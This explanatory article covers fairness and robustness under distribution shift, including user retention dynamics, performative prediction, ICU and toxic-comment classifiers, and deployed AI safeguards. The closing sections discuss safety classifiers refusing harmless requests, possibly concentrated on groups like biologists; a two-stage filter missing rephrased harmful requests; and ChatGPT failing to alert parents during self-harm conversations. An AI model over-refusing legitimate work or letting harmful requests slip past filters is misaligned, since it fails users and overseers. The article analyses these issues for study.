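A computer program simulated the users. It could change only the third pair of readings, using an extra infrared lamp and a rotating filter whose settings could depend on the label. Training data came from three environments with 10,000 measurements each. The settings didn't depend on the label in one environment, and depended on it to different degrees in the other two. As a result, the third infrared reading predicted the label very well in training.

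The researchers prepared 49 candidate interventions. The program used 500 measurements per candidate to choose the one with the lowest average prediction, and the researchers measured the classifier's error on another 500.

The program could substantially lower the average prediction only when the classifier used all the features. That classifier also had the highest error once the program had many interventions to choose from. The classifiers without the third pair of readings kept nearly the same error however many interventions were available. The colours and the second pair of readings together gave the lowest error. Stabilised classification, a version of stabilised regression for yes-or-no labels, selected this combination without needing a causal graph. The paper plots the errors but doesn't list their values.

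The experiment may understate the danger of using all the features. Even in the widest test, the program could choose only among the 24 interventions closest to a reference setting similar to the training environments. This limit excluded 25 of the 30 interventions that reversed how the lamp or the filter responded to the label. The measurements are real, but no people took part, so the experiment provides no evidence about how often users try to game a classifier or how well they succeed.

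### When badly served users leave

A service that retrains on its users' data gradually loses information about those who leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this with one equation for each group:

users next round = users now × retention rate + new users

The retention rate falls as the group's loss rises.

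In the earlier example, X2 agrees with the label 90% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B. Suppose the service starts with 700 users in A and 300 in B, users leave whenever the classifier is wrong about them, and 100 new users join each group every round. At the start, X2 agrees with the label in 81% of all cases, slightly more than X1's 80%, so ordinary training produces a classifier that follows X2. Group DRO produces one that follows X1.

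| | Group A, ordinary training | Group B, ordinary training | Group A, group DRO | Group B, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 10% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Users at the start | 700 | 300 | 700 | 300 |
| Users after one round | 730 | 280 | 660 | 340 |
| Users in the long run | 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 500 |

Under ordinary training, group B's share falls from 30% to 20%, so X2 agrees with the label even more often in the next round. If the service had started with 600 users in A and 400 in B, X2 would have agreed with the label in only 78% of cases. Ordinary training would then have used X1, and both groups would have ended with 500 users. The long-run result depends on whether A ever exceeds two thirds of the users. The service also has more users when it neglects group B (1,250 rather than 1,000), so it may have no commercial reason to intervene.

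### How a small imbalance grows

Even a service that starts with equal groups can drift away from equality. In an example by Hashimoto and colleagues, a service must choose one number for everybody. Half the users want −1 and half want +1, and the loss is the squared distance from what a user wants. Ordinary training produces the average, 0, so each user has a loss of 1. The retention rate is e^(−loss), which here is 37%.

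Suppose the group that wants +1 becomes 1% larger than normal, and the other group 1% smaller. The average moves to 0.01, so the first group's loss falls to 0.98 and its retention rate rises to 37.5%. In the next round, that group is 1.1% larger than normal. The imbalance grows by about a tenth every round, and the service eventually gives one group exactly what it wants.

For k groups of equal size and equal loss, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that ordinary training is unstable if

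s > k × (1 − retention rate) / (fall in retention per unit of loss)

Here s measures how strongly a change in the mix of users changes the groups' losses after retraining. It is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the slopes of the groups' losses. In the example, s is 4 and the right-hand side is 2 × 0.63/0.37 = 3.4, so equality is unstable. A service is safer if users don't react much to errors, or if one classifier can serve all groups well.

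### A limit on every group's loss

Hashimoto and colleagues propose DRO as a remedy that doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. If a group makes up a share α of the users, no type of case can be more than 1/α times as common in the group as in the whole population. The group's distribution therefore can't be too far from that of the population. For any group that makes up no more than half the users,

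group's loss ≤ worst-case loss over all distributions within distance (1/α − 1)²

where the distance is the chi-square divergence, the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the two distributions. Minimising the right-hand side limits the loss of every group whose share is at least α. If this limit is low enough, and each group also has more than a share α of the new users, no group falls below α in the next round and the guarantee continues. Hashimoto and colleagues admit that this condition is hard to check in practice.

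In one simulation, two groups of equal size needed somewhat different classifiers. One group usually lost accuracy quickly after about 300 rounds of ordinary training, but its accuracy stayed at about 80% with DRO.

Like CVaR training, the method can guard against populations unlike any real group, and its bound on a group's loss is then too loose to be useful. The bound is tight when all members of a group have a similar loss, which is rarely true of classification errors. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn against using the method for loans or admissions, because the high-loss cases it protects may not match any real disadvantaged group.

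The method has a further problem if users manipulate their data as well as leave. It gives more weight to cases with high losses, which someone can create deliberately by submitting false data. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can both protect unknown minorities and resist such attacks.

### Autocomplete for two dialects

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), on software that suggests the next word as a user types. They used 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted into African-American and Standard American English by the writers' estimated demographics. They trained on five mixes of these tweets, with between 10% and 90% African-American English, and for each mix they trained separate models with ordinary training and with DRO.

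Each of 1,000 online workers used one of the ten systems to retype ten tweets in one dialect. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink.

DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and the retention rate from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English. If these retention rates stayed the same and new users kept arriving at a steady rate, the African-American English group would end up twice as large with DRO as without it. Workers' comments suggested they cared more about the completion of slang than of common words.

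The study supports the link between training method and satisfaction better than it supports the predicted growth. Nobody left a service, and people who say they would stop using a product may keep using it if they have no alternative. The workers were also assigned a dialect instead of writing in their own.

In later research on fairness over time, Peet-Pare and colleagues combine DRO with a model of how the population reacts to the classifier. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) calls two of their method's assumptions unrealistic, one about how smooth the objective is and one about how much the worst-case distributions change in response to the classifier.

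### Retraining instead of worst-case protection

A developer could also release a classifier, see how users react, and retrain it on the new data. Perdomo and colleagues formulated this problem generally in 2020 and called it performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes it as a cycle in which the developer optimises a model and its release then shifts the distribution. A classifier's performative risk is its risk in the population that results from its release.

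*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets out two goals. A classifier is performatively stable if it is the best one for the population it produces, so that retraining wouldn't change it. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest risk when each classifier is evaluated on the population it would produce. The optimal classifier's risk can't be higher than a stable one's. Repeated retraining converges to a stable classifier under conditions that limit how strongly the population reacts to a small change in the classifier.

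The audit example violates these conditions. If the platform follows X2, all users set it to 0 and the error is 50%. X2 is then constant in the new data, so retraining gives a classifier that follows X1. Users then gain nothing by changing X2, so they stop, and X2 becomes 90% accurate again. The next retraining therefore returns to X2. If the developer always retrains on only the latest data, the error alternates between 50% and 20%, averaging 35%.

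Keeping the X1 rule would give an error of 20% in every round. No classifier can do better if everybody reacts, because each user picks the value of X2 that suits her and only X1 is left to tell users apart. The X1 rule is performatively optimal but not stable. The data collected under it make X2 look like the better feature, so a developer can keep the rule only by not retraining on them.

Retraining converges for groups A and B, but it can converge to the unequal outcome. With 1,000 users in A and 250 in B, the classifier that follows X2 is the best for the population it has produced. Aiming for the performative optimum wouldn't help group B either, because the average error is 16% in the unequal outcome and 20% when the groups are equal. To help group B, the developer would have to minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss.

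The two approaches also need different data. Kühne and colleagues point out that a developer can compare classifiers in their game before releasing any, possibly with a single dataset. Retraining requires a series of releases with labels from each, and users bear the errors in the meantime. That may be acceptable for word suggestions, where the service quickly sees what the user typed, but it is less acceptable for loans, where a lender may wait years to learn who repays and never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

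Some researchers combine distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) with performative prediction. A developer who has a model of how users will react can use it to look for the performative optimum, but the model may be wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) minimise the worst-case risk over reactions close to the predicted one. They prove that the resulting classifier approximates the true optimum even if the model is wrong, and their experiments suggest that it can perform better than one optimised for the predicted reaction alone. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) applies DRO in each round of retraining. It proves that the process converges to a stable classifier, or close to one if the calculations are approximate, and bounds how much worse this classifier can be than the optimum.

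Neither invariant features nor the game covers predictions that change the label directly. For example, if a navigation app recommends the fastest route to enough drivers, the route becomes congested. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats such a prediction as one of the causes of the label. A new classifier then changes how the label arises, even for users whose features stay the same. Data from a single classifier may not be enough to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features, because the same features always led to the same prediction. The app could separate the two effects by recommending a different route to some drivers at random.

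## What happens in hospitals, comment moderation and AI services

The studies of intensive-care patients and toxic comments described here tested classifiers on records that had already been collected. Such records usually come with labels, so errors are easy to count, but nobody acts on the predictions. The figures on screening conversations with a language model come from live traffic, and the system that estimates users' ages is also in use. Classifiers in use affect real patients and users, though their operators may never learn which predictions were wrong.

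### Predicting emergencies in intensive care

Londschien and colleagues tested anchor regression and anchor boosting on records of about 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. Both methods penalise a model whose average error differs between databases. The records are historical, so the predictions didn't affect anyone's treatment.

Two of the four tasks were to predict an emergency. One was circulatory failure within the next eight hours, defined as high blood lactate together with low blood pressure or treatment to raise it. The other was severe kidney injury within the next 48 hours, identified by high creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys remove), low urine output or the start of dialysis. Only a change from stable to unstable counted, so a model got no credit for recognising an emergency already under way. The remaining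 two tasks were to predict the lactate level in four hours and the creatinine level in 24 hours.

The models used 100 to 200 features, such as the average and trend of a patient's vital signs over recent hours. Some of these features are likely to be unstable. Vasopressors, for example, are drugs that should raise blood pressure in any hospital. Their use also predicts death because doctors give them to severely ill patients, but how strongly it does so depends on each hospital's treatment policy.

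The databases also differ in how often circulatory failure followed, with 1.2% of cases in one and 17.8% in another. Hospitals used different equipment and software, and some rarely recorded blood pressure. Londschien and colleagues chose six core databases and tested on each after training on the other five. They judged the other three too dissimilar to train on and used them only for testing in the main experiments. One covers children, one covers patients with suspected infections, and one has sparser data.

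The table shows how much the anchor penalty reduced the mean squared error for creatinine, compared with the same model without the penalty. A dash means that Londschien and colleagues did not report an improvement.

| Database held out | Patients | Boosted trees | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, 207 US hospitals | 188,257 | about 1% | minor |
| MIMIC-IV, Boston, 2008–2022 | 65,204 | – | – |
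| HiRID, Switzerland | 33,586 | about 1% | – |
| MIMIC-III, Boston, 2001–2008 | 27,337 | about 1% | minor |
| SICdb, Salzburg | 21,403 | – | 1–3% |
| AUMCdb, Amsterdam | 19,993 | – | – |
| NWICU, Chicago area (sparser data) | 22,969 | about 1% | – |
| PICdb, China (children) | 12,565 | about 3% | 1–3% |
| Zigong, China (infections) | 2,583 | – | 1–3% |

The two MIMIC databases come from the same hospital in Boston. When one was held out, the other was in the training data, so these two rows test a change of period and record system more than a change of hospital.

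The score for kidney injury was the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. The penalty improved the boosted model's score by about 4% for the children in PICdb and about 1% in some other databases. It also helped with circulatory failure and lactate in some databases, often the three dissimilar ones. This pattern fits the theory of anchor regression, which predicts the most protection where the shift is largest.

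### Is an improvement of 1% worth having?

Londschien and colleagues asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train a model from scratch that is as good as the external one. They trained models on 25, 35, 50 and more local patients, repeated this with 20 random samples, and found the number at which the median result matched the external model's.

In the best cases, the anchor penalty roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match the external model. It did so for boosting on MIMIC-III and for the linear model on eICU, SICdb and Zigong, although the linear model's percentage gain on eICU was small. For the children in PICdb, where the percentage gain was large, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the external model even with the penalty.

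A hospital might not get the full benefit, because these gains depend on a good choice of γ, the strength of the penalty. Leaving out one core database at a time and minimising the average error usually gave a γ between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider this range reasonable for the core databases but too small for the dissimilar ones. Minimising the worst error instead is also a problem, because a database may have a high error only because its patients are hard to predict.

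The best γ for the linear model also depended on the ordinary penalty against large coefficients. Making that penalty ten times stronger lowered the best γ by a factor of about ten. This dependence makes it harder to set γ from a guess about the size of future shifts, and Londschien and colleagues know of no earlier work that explains it.

The choice of anchor seems to have mattered less. Besides the database itself, the anchors tested were a combination of database, ward, year, insurance and type of admission; diagnosis codes; and each patient's identity. With every choice, some value of γ improved the linear model's lactate predictions on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. Staff usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes aren't an upstream variable and the theory doesn't cover them.

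In other large studies, methods for new environments often did no better than simple baselines. Londschien and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues (2022) on clinical data that change over time and by Rockenschaub and colleagues (2024) on intensive-care models trained at several institutions. These results don't necessarily conflict with the gains for boosted trees in the table, which average less than 1% over the nine databases. A study with more similar hospitals could easily have found no gain.

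### Three regimes of local data

A hospital that can label some of its own patients has more options. Londschien and colleagues distinguish three regimes by the amount of local data:

| Labelled local patients | Best model |
|---|---|
| Very few | The external model, unchanged |
| A moderate number | The external model, refitted to local patients |
| Very many | A new model trained only on local patients |

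Refitting keeps the rules that sort patients into branches of the boosted trees and changes only the numbers at the ends of the branches. Each new number is a weighted average of the old one and the one that best fits the local patients. For example, if the old number is 0.20 with a weight of 60% and the local one is 0.10, the new number is 0.16. Branches that no local patient reaches keep their old numbers. For linear models, a penalty keeps the new coefficients close to the old ones.

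The hospital chooses the weight by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to four fifths of its local patients and testing it on the rest. It can also use its local labels to choose γ this way, a choice that is difficult without them.

For five of the six core databases, a model trained only on local data needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the external model, depending on the database and task. Refitting the external model remained useful until the hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients. Some of these estimates are extrapolated beyond the number of patients in a database.

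HiRID, the Swiss database, grew by about 3,700 patients a year. At that rate, a hospital would need roughly 3 to 13 years to collect enough of its own data that external data stop helping. Adult intensive-care units may therefore usually be in the middle regime.

For the children's hospital, the external data helped predict lactate or creatinine only about as much as data from 100 local patients would. For these tasks, a few months of local labels help more than a penalty on the external model. Collecting more external data also has limited value. Londschien and colleagues cite a scaling law from Burger and colleagues' work on a large intensive-care model, in which quadrupling the external data helps about as much as doubling the local data.

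### Invariant training on toxic comments

Perspective API, a Google-backed toxicity classifier used on real websites, had trouble because the relation between toxicity and mentions of an identity varies between settings. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues give the example that mentioning a racial minority may be a strong sign of a toxic comment on a white supremacist forum but would be a much weaker sign on a more welcoming one.

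They tested whether invariant risk minimisation (IRM) could remove the reliance on such mentions, using comments from the CivilComments dataset. About 28% of the comments about Black people were toxic, compared with 11% of all comments.

Adragna and colleagues created artificial environments by sampling the comments so that half were toxic and half were about a chosen identity. In one training environment, 80% of the comments about that identity were toxic and 20% of the others were. In the other, the rates were 90% and 10%. The relation reversed in the new environment, where 10% of the comments about the identity were toxic and 90% of the others were. The coloured digits used the same rates for colour.

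A language model turned each comment into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression predicted toxicity from them. The table shows the regression's accuracy with ordinary training and with IRM.

| Identity | Training environments, ordinary | Training environments, IRM | New environment, ordinary | New environment, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
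| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM improved accuracy in the new environment by 5 to 10 points for three of the four identities. It also reduced the differences in error rates between comments about the identity and other comments. This gap, averaged over false positives and false negatives, fell from 50 to 30 points for comments about Black people and from 49 to 33 for comments about Muslims.

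But random guessing is right 50% of the time, so even the better classifier was barely usable. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier fully invariant to the identity could reach about 80% accuracy.

To check whether IRM relied less on identity, the researchers gave both classifiers an extra feature indicating whether the comment was about the chosen group. Accuracy in the new environment fell by 8 to 16 points with ordinary training and by 2 to 6 points with IRM, so IRM had reduced the dependence on identity but not eliminated it.

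### An invariant feature that is not a cause

Adragna and colleagues suspected that IRM was using the length of the comments. They represented each comment first by the sum of the numbers for its words, which tends to be larger for longer comments, and then by their average, which doesn't depend on length in this way. With the sum, IRM was 62.3% accurate in the new environment. With the average, its accuracy was at chance level, 50.0%, in both the training and the new environments.

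The test is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of length, because averaging also makes all the word features much smaller, and a model with a penalty on large coefficients has more difficulty using small inputs. If the explanation is right, the classifier had learned a relation that might fail on another website. Adragna and colleagues mention Twitter, where a character limit makes comments more alike in length.

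Adragna and colleagues also chose the settings for both methods partly by accuracy in the new environment. A moderation company couldn't do this before launch, so IRM might perform worse in practice. They suggest using the different forums of a large website as natural environments. The relation between identity and toxicity might vary less across those forums than in their experiment, which would give IRM less information about what to ignore.

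### Refusals on live traffic

Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, has built classifiers that screen conversations and block harmful ones. Anthropic reported that the 2025 version did not significantly raise the refusal rate on live traffic from its Free and Pro users. The measured increase was 0.38 percentage points, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*.

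These statements are compatible because a sample can be too small to distinguish a real increase from chance. An increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. Anthropic has since acknowledged that the first version made Claude somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions, and says the next version has a much lower refusal rate.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on that version, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic. In the system's first stage, a classifier that uses little compute examines every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. If the first stage flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the second refused 1% of those, the false-positive rate would be 0.05%.

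The second stage can correct false alarms from the first, but it never receives the harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. If a new group of users phrased harmful requests in a way the first classifier didn't detect, improving the second classifier wouldn't help. An operator therefore has to check the first stage separately when the user population changes.

A refusal rate also includes correct refusals, so it differs from a false-positive rate. If a system refused 500 exchanges in a million, including all 100 that were harmful, the other 400 refusals would be mistakes. The false-positive rate would be about 0.04%, but 80% of the people refused would have done nothing wrong.

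A very low average refusal rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose the average is 0.05%, and 1% of exchanges come from biologists whose legitimate questions resemble dangerous ones. If all the refusals fell on them, their refusal rate would be 5%, a hundred times the average.

### Estimating who is under 18

In January 2026, OpenAI began using a classifier to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the classifier's signals include the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and how usage changes over time. If it predicts the user is a minor, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play.

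Some of these signals could be unstable features. Late-afternoon activity may suggest a pupil in one country and an office worker in another, and a new account is weak evidence of age in a country where the service has just launched. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, overall or by group, so outsiders can't judge how large this problem is.

The Decoder, an online publication, relayed a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026 that the system had classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. It also put the number of underage users at about 100 million a week. If the 12% applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. The error rate comes from press reporting, not from a study published by OpenAI.

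TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, in which the system placed adults in the teenage version. OpenAI lets them restore full access by verifying their age with a selfie through an outside company, Persona, which may also ask for an official document. OpenAI says its predictions can change over time, so an adult who was first classified correctly may still have to verify their age later.

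The verification process also gives an incomplete picture of the errors. Adults who lose access have a reason to appeal, but those who don't want to share a selfie may not. Minors who receive the adult version have no reason to appeal. A developer who counted only successful appeals would therefore undercount wrongly restricted adults and miss wrongly classified minors altogether.

### Alerts that parents did not receive

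ChatGPT also offers to notify parents if it detects signs that a teenager is in acute distress. In October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested this on the live service. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers posing as teenagers discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert.

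These conversations were simulated, so they don't provide a miss rate for real teenagers, but they show that the alert can fail when a parent would expect it to work. The alert's performance may also vary by country. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that parental alerts varied across four countries in tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Success in one country would therefore be weak evidence that the alerts work in another.

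### How operators adapt to a new population

Robust training has had little influence on clinical practice so far. Ploddi and colleagues reviewed methods for developing clinical models that work in new populations. Their searches, which ran until September 2023, found 1,761 articles, but only 18 met the criteria. Two of these concerned distributionally robust models that minimise worst-case risk. They write that causal methods for this purpose are "rarely used in practice", possibly because few people know about them.

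OpenAI's announcement describes the inputs of its age classifier and the remedy for errors but not the training objective, so it gives no evidence about whether OpenAI uses DRO or invariant training.

According to Ploddi and colleagues, clinical teams commonly update an existing model instead. They may re-estimate its coefficients on new data, combine it with similar models or keep updating it over time. The simplest update is recalibration, which changes just two numbers:

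new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The number a raises or lowers all the forecasts, which is enough to correct for a new base rate, and b makes them more or less extreme.

This step matters even after training on varied data. Ploddi and colleagues describe a study, Reps (2022), that combined models from several health databases and tested the result on a database left out of training. The combined model was better at ranking patients by risk, but its probabilities were still poorly calibrated.

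Recalibration can't correct every error, because it gives the same new forecast to all patients who had the same old one. In the two-feature example, if q falls from 90% to 10%, no choice of a and b gives correct forecasts. The correct ranking of the four feature combinations has changed, and the formula can only preserve or reverse the old ranking. The developer would have to refit the weights on the features.

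### Thresholds, checks and monitoring

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the score threshold at which it raises an alarm. The health systems that used the commercial sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. Setting the threshold requires labelled data from local patients. A hospital needs roughly 100 sepsis cases to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share that the model catches. That means about 1,400 patient encounters if 7.1% involve sepsis, but 4,500 if only 2.2% do.

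The right threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. OpenAI applies the safer version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of a user's age, which in effect sets a low threshold for treating someone as a minor. If giving a minor the adult version were nine times as harmful as restricting an adult, the best threshold would be a 10% chance that the user is a minor. A lower threshold also creates more work because more adults have to verify their age.

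Local validation before launch does not protect against later changes, so operators also need to monitor the classifier. OpenAI says it will track the rollout of age prediction and use what it learns about the signals to improve accuracy. Tracking can detect a change in the overall restriction rate fairly quickly, but a change that affects one small group is much harder to find.

Only 0.05% of exchanges in Claude's traffic are refused, which makes it hard to compare refusal rates for small groups of users. In a million exchanges, a group that accounts for 1% of traffic would have 10,000 exchanges and, at the average rate, about five refusals. By chance alone, that number could easily be anywhere from two to nine, so the operator couldn't tell whether the group's rate was average or twice as high. With ten million exchanges, the group would have about 50 refusals at the average rate and 100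 at twice that rate, which are easy to tell apart. The operator would still have to know which users belong to the group, and someone would have to review the refused conversations to find out how many refusals were wrong.
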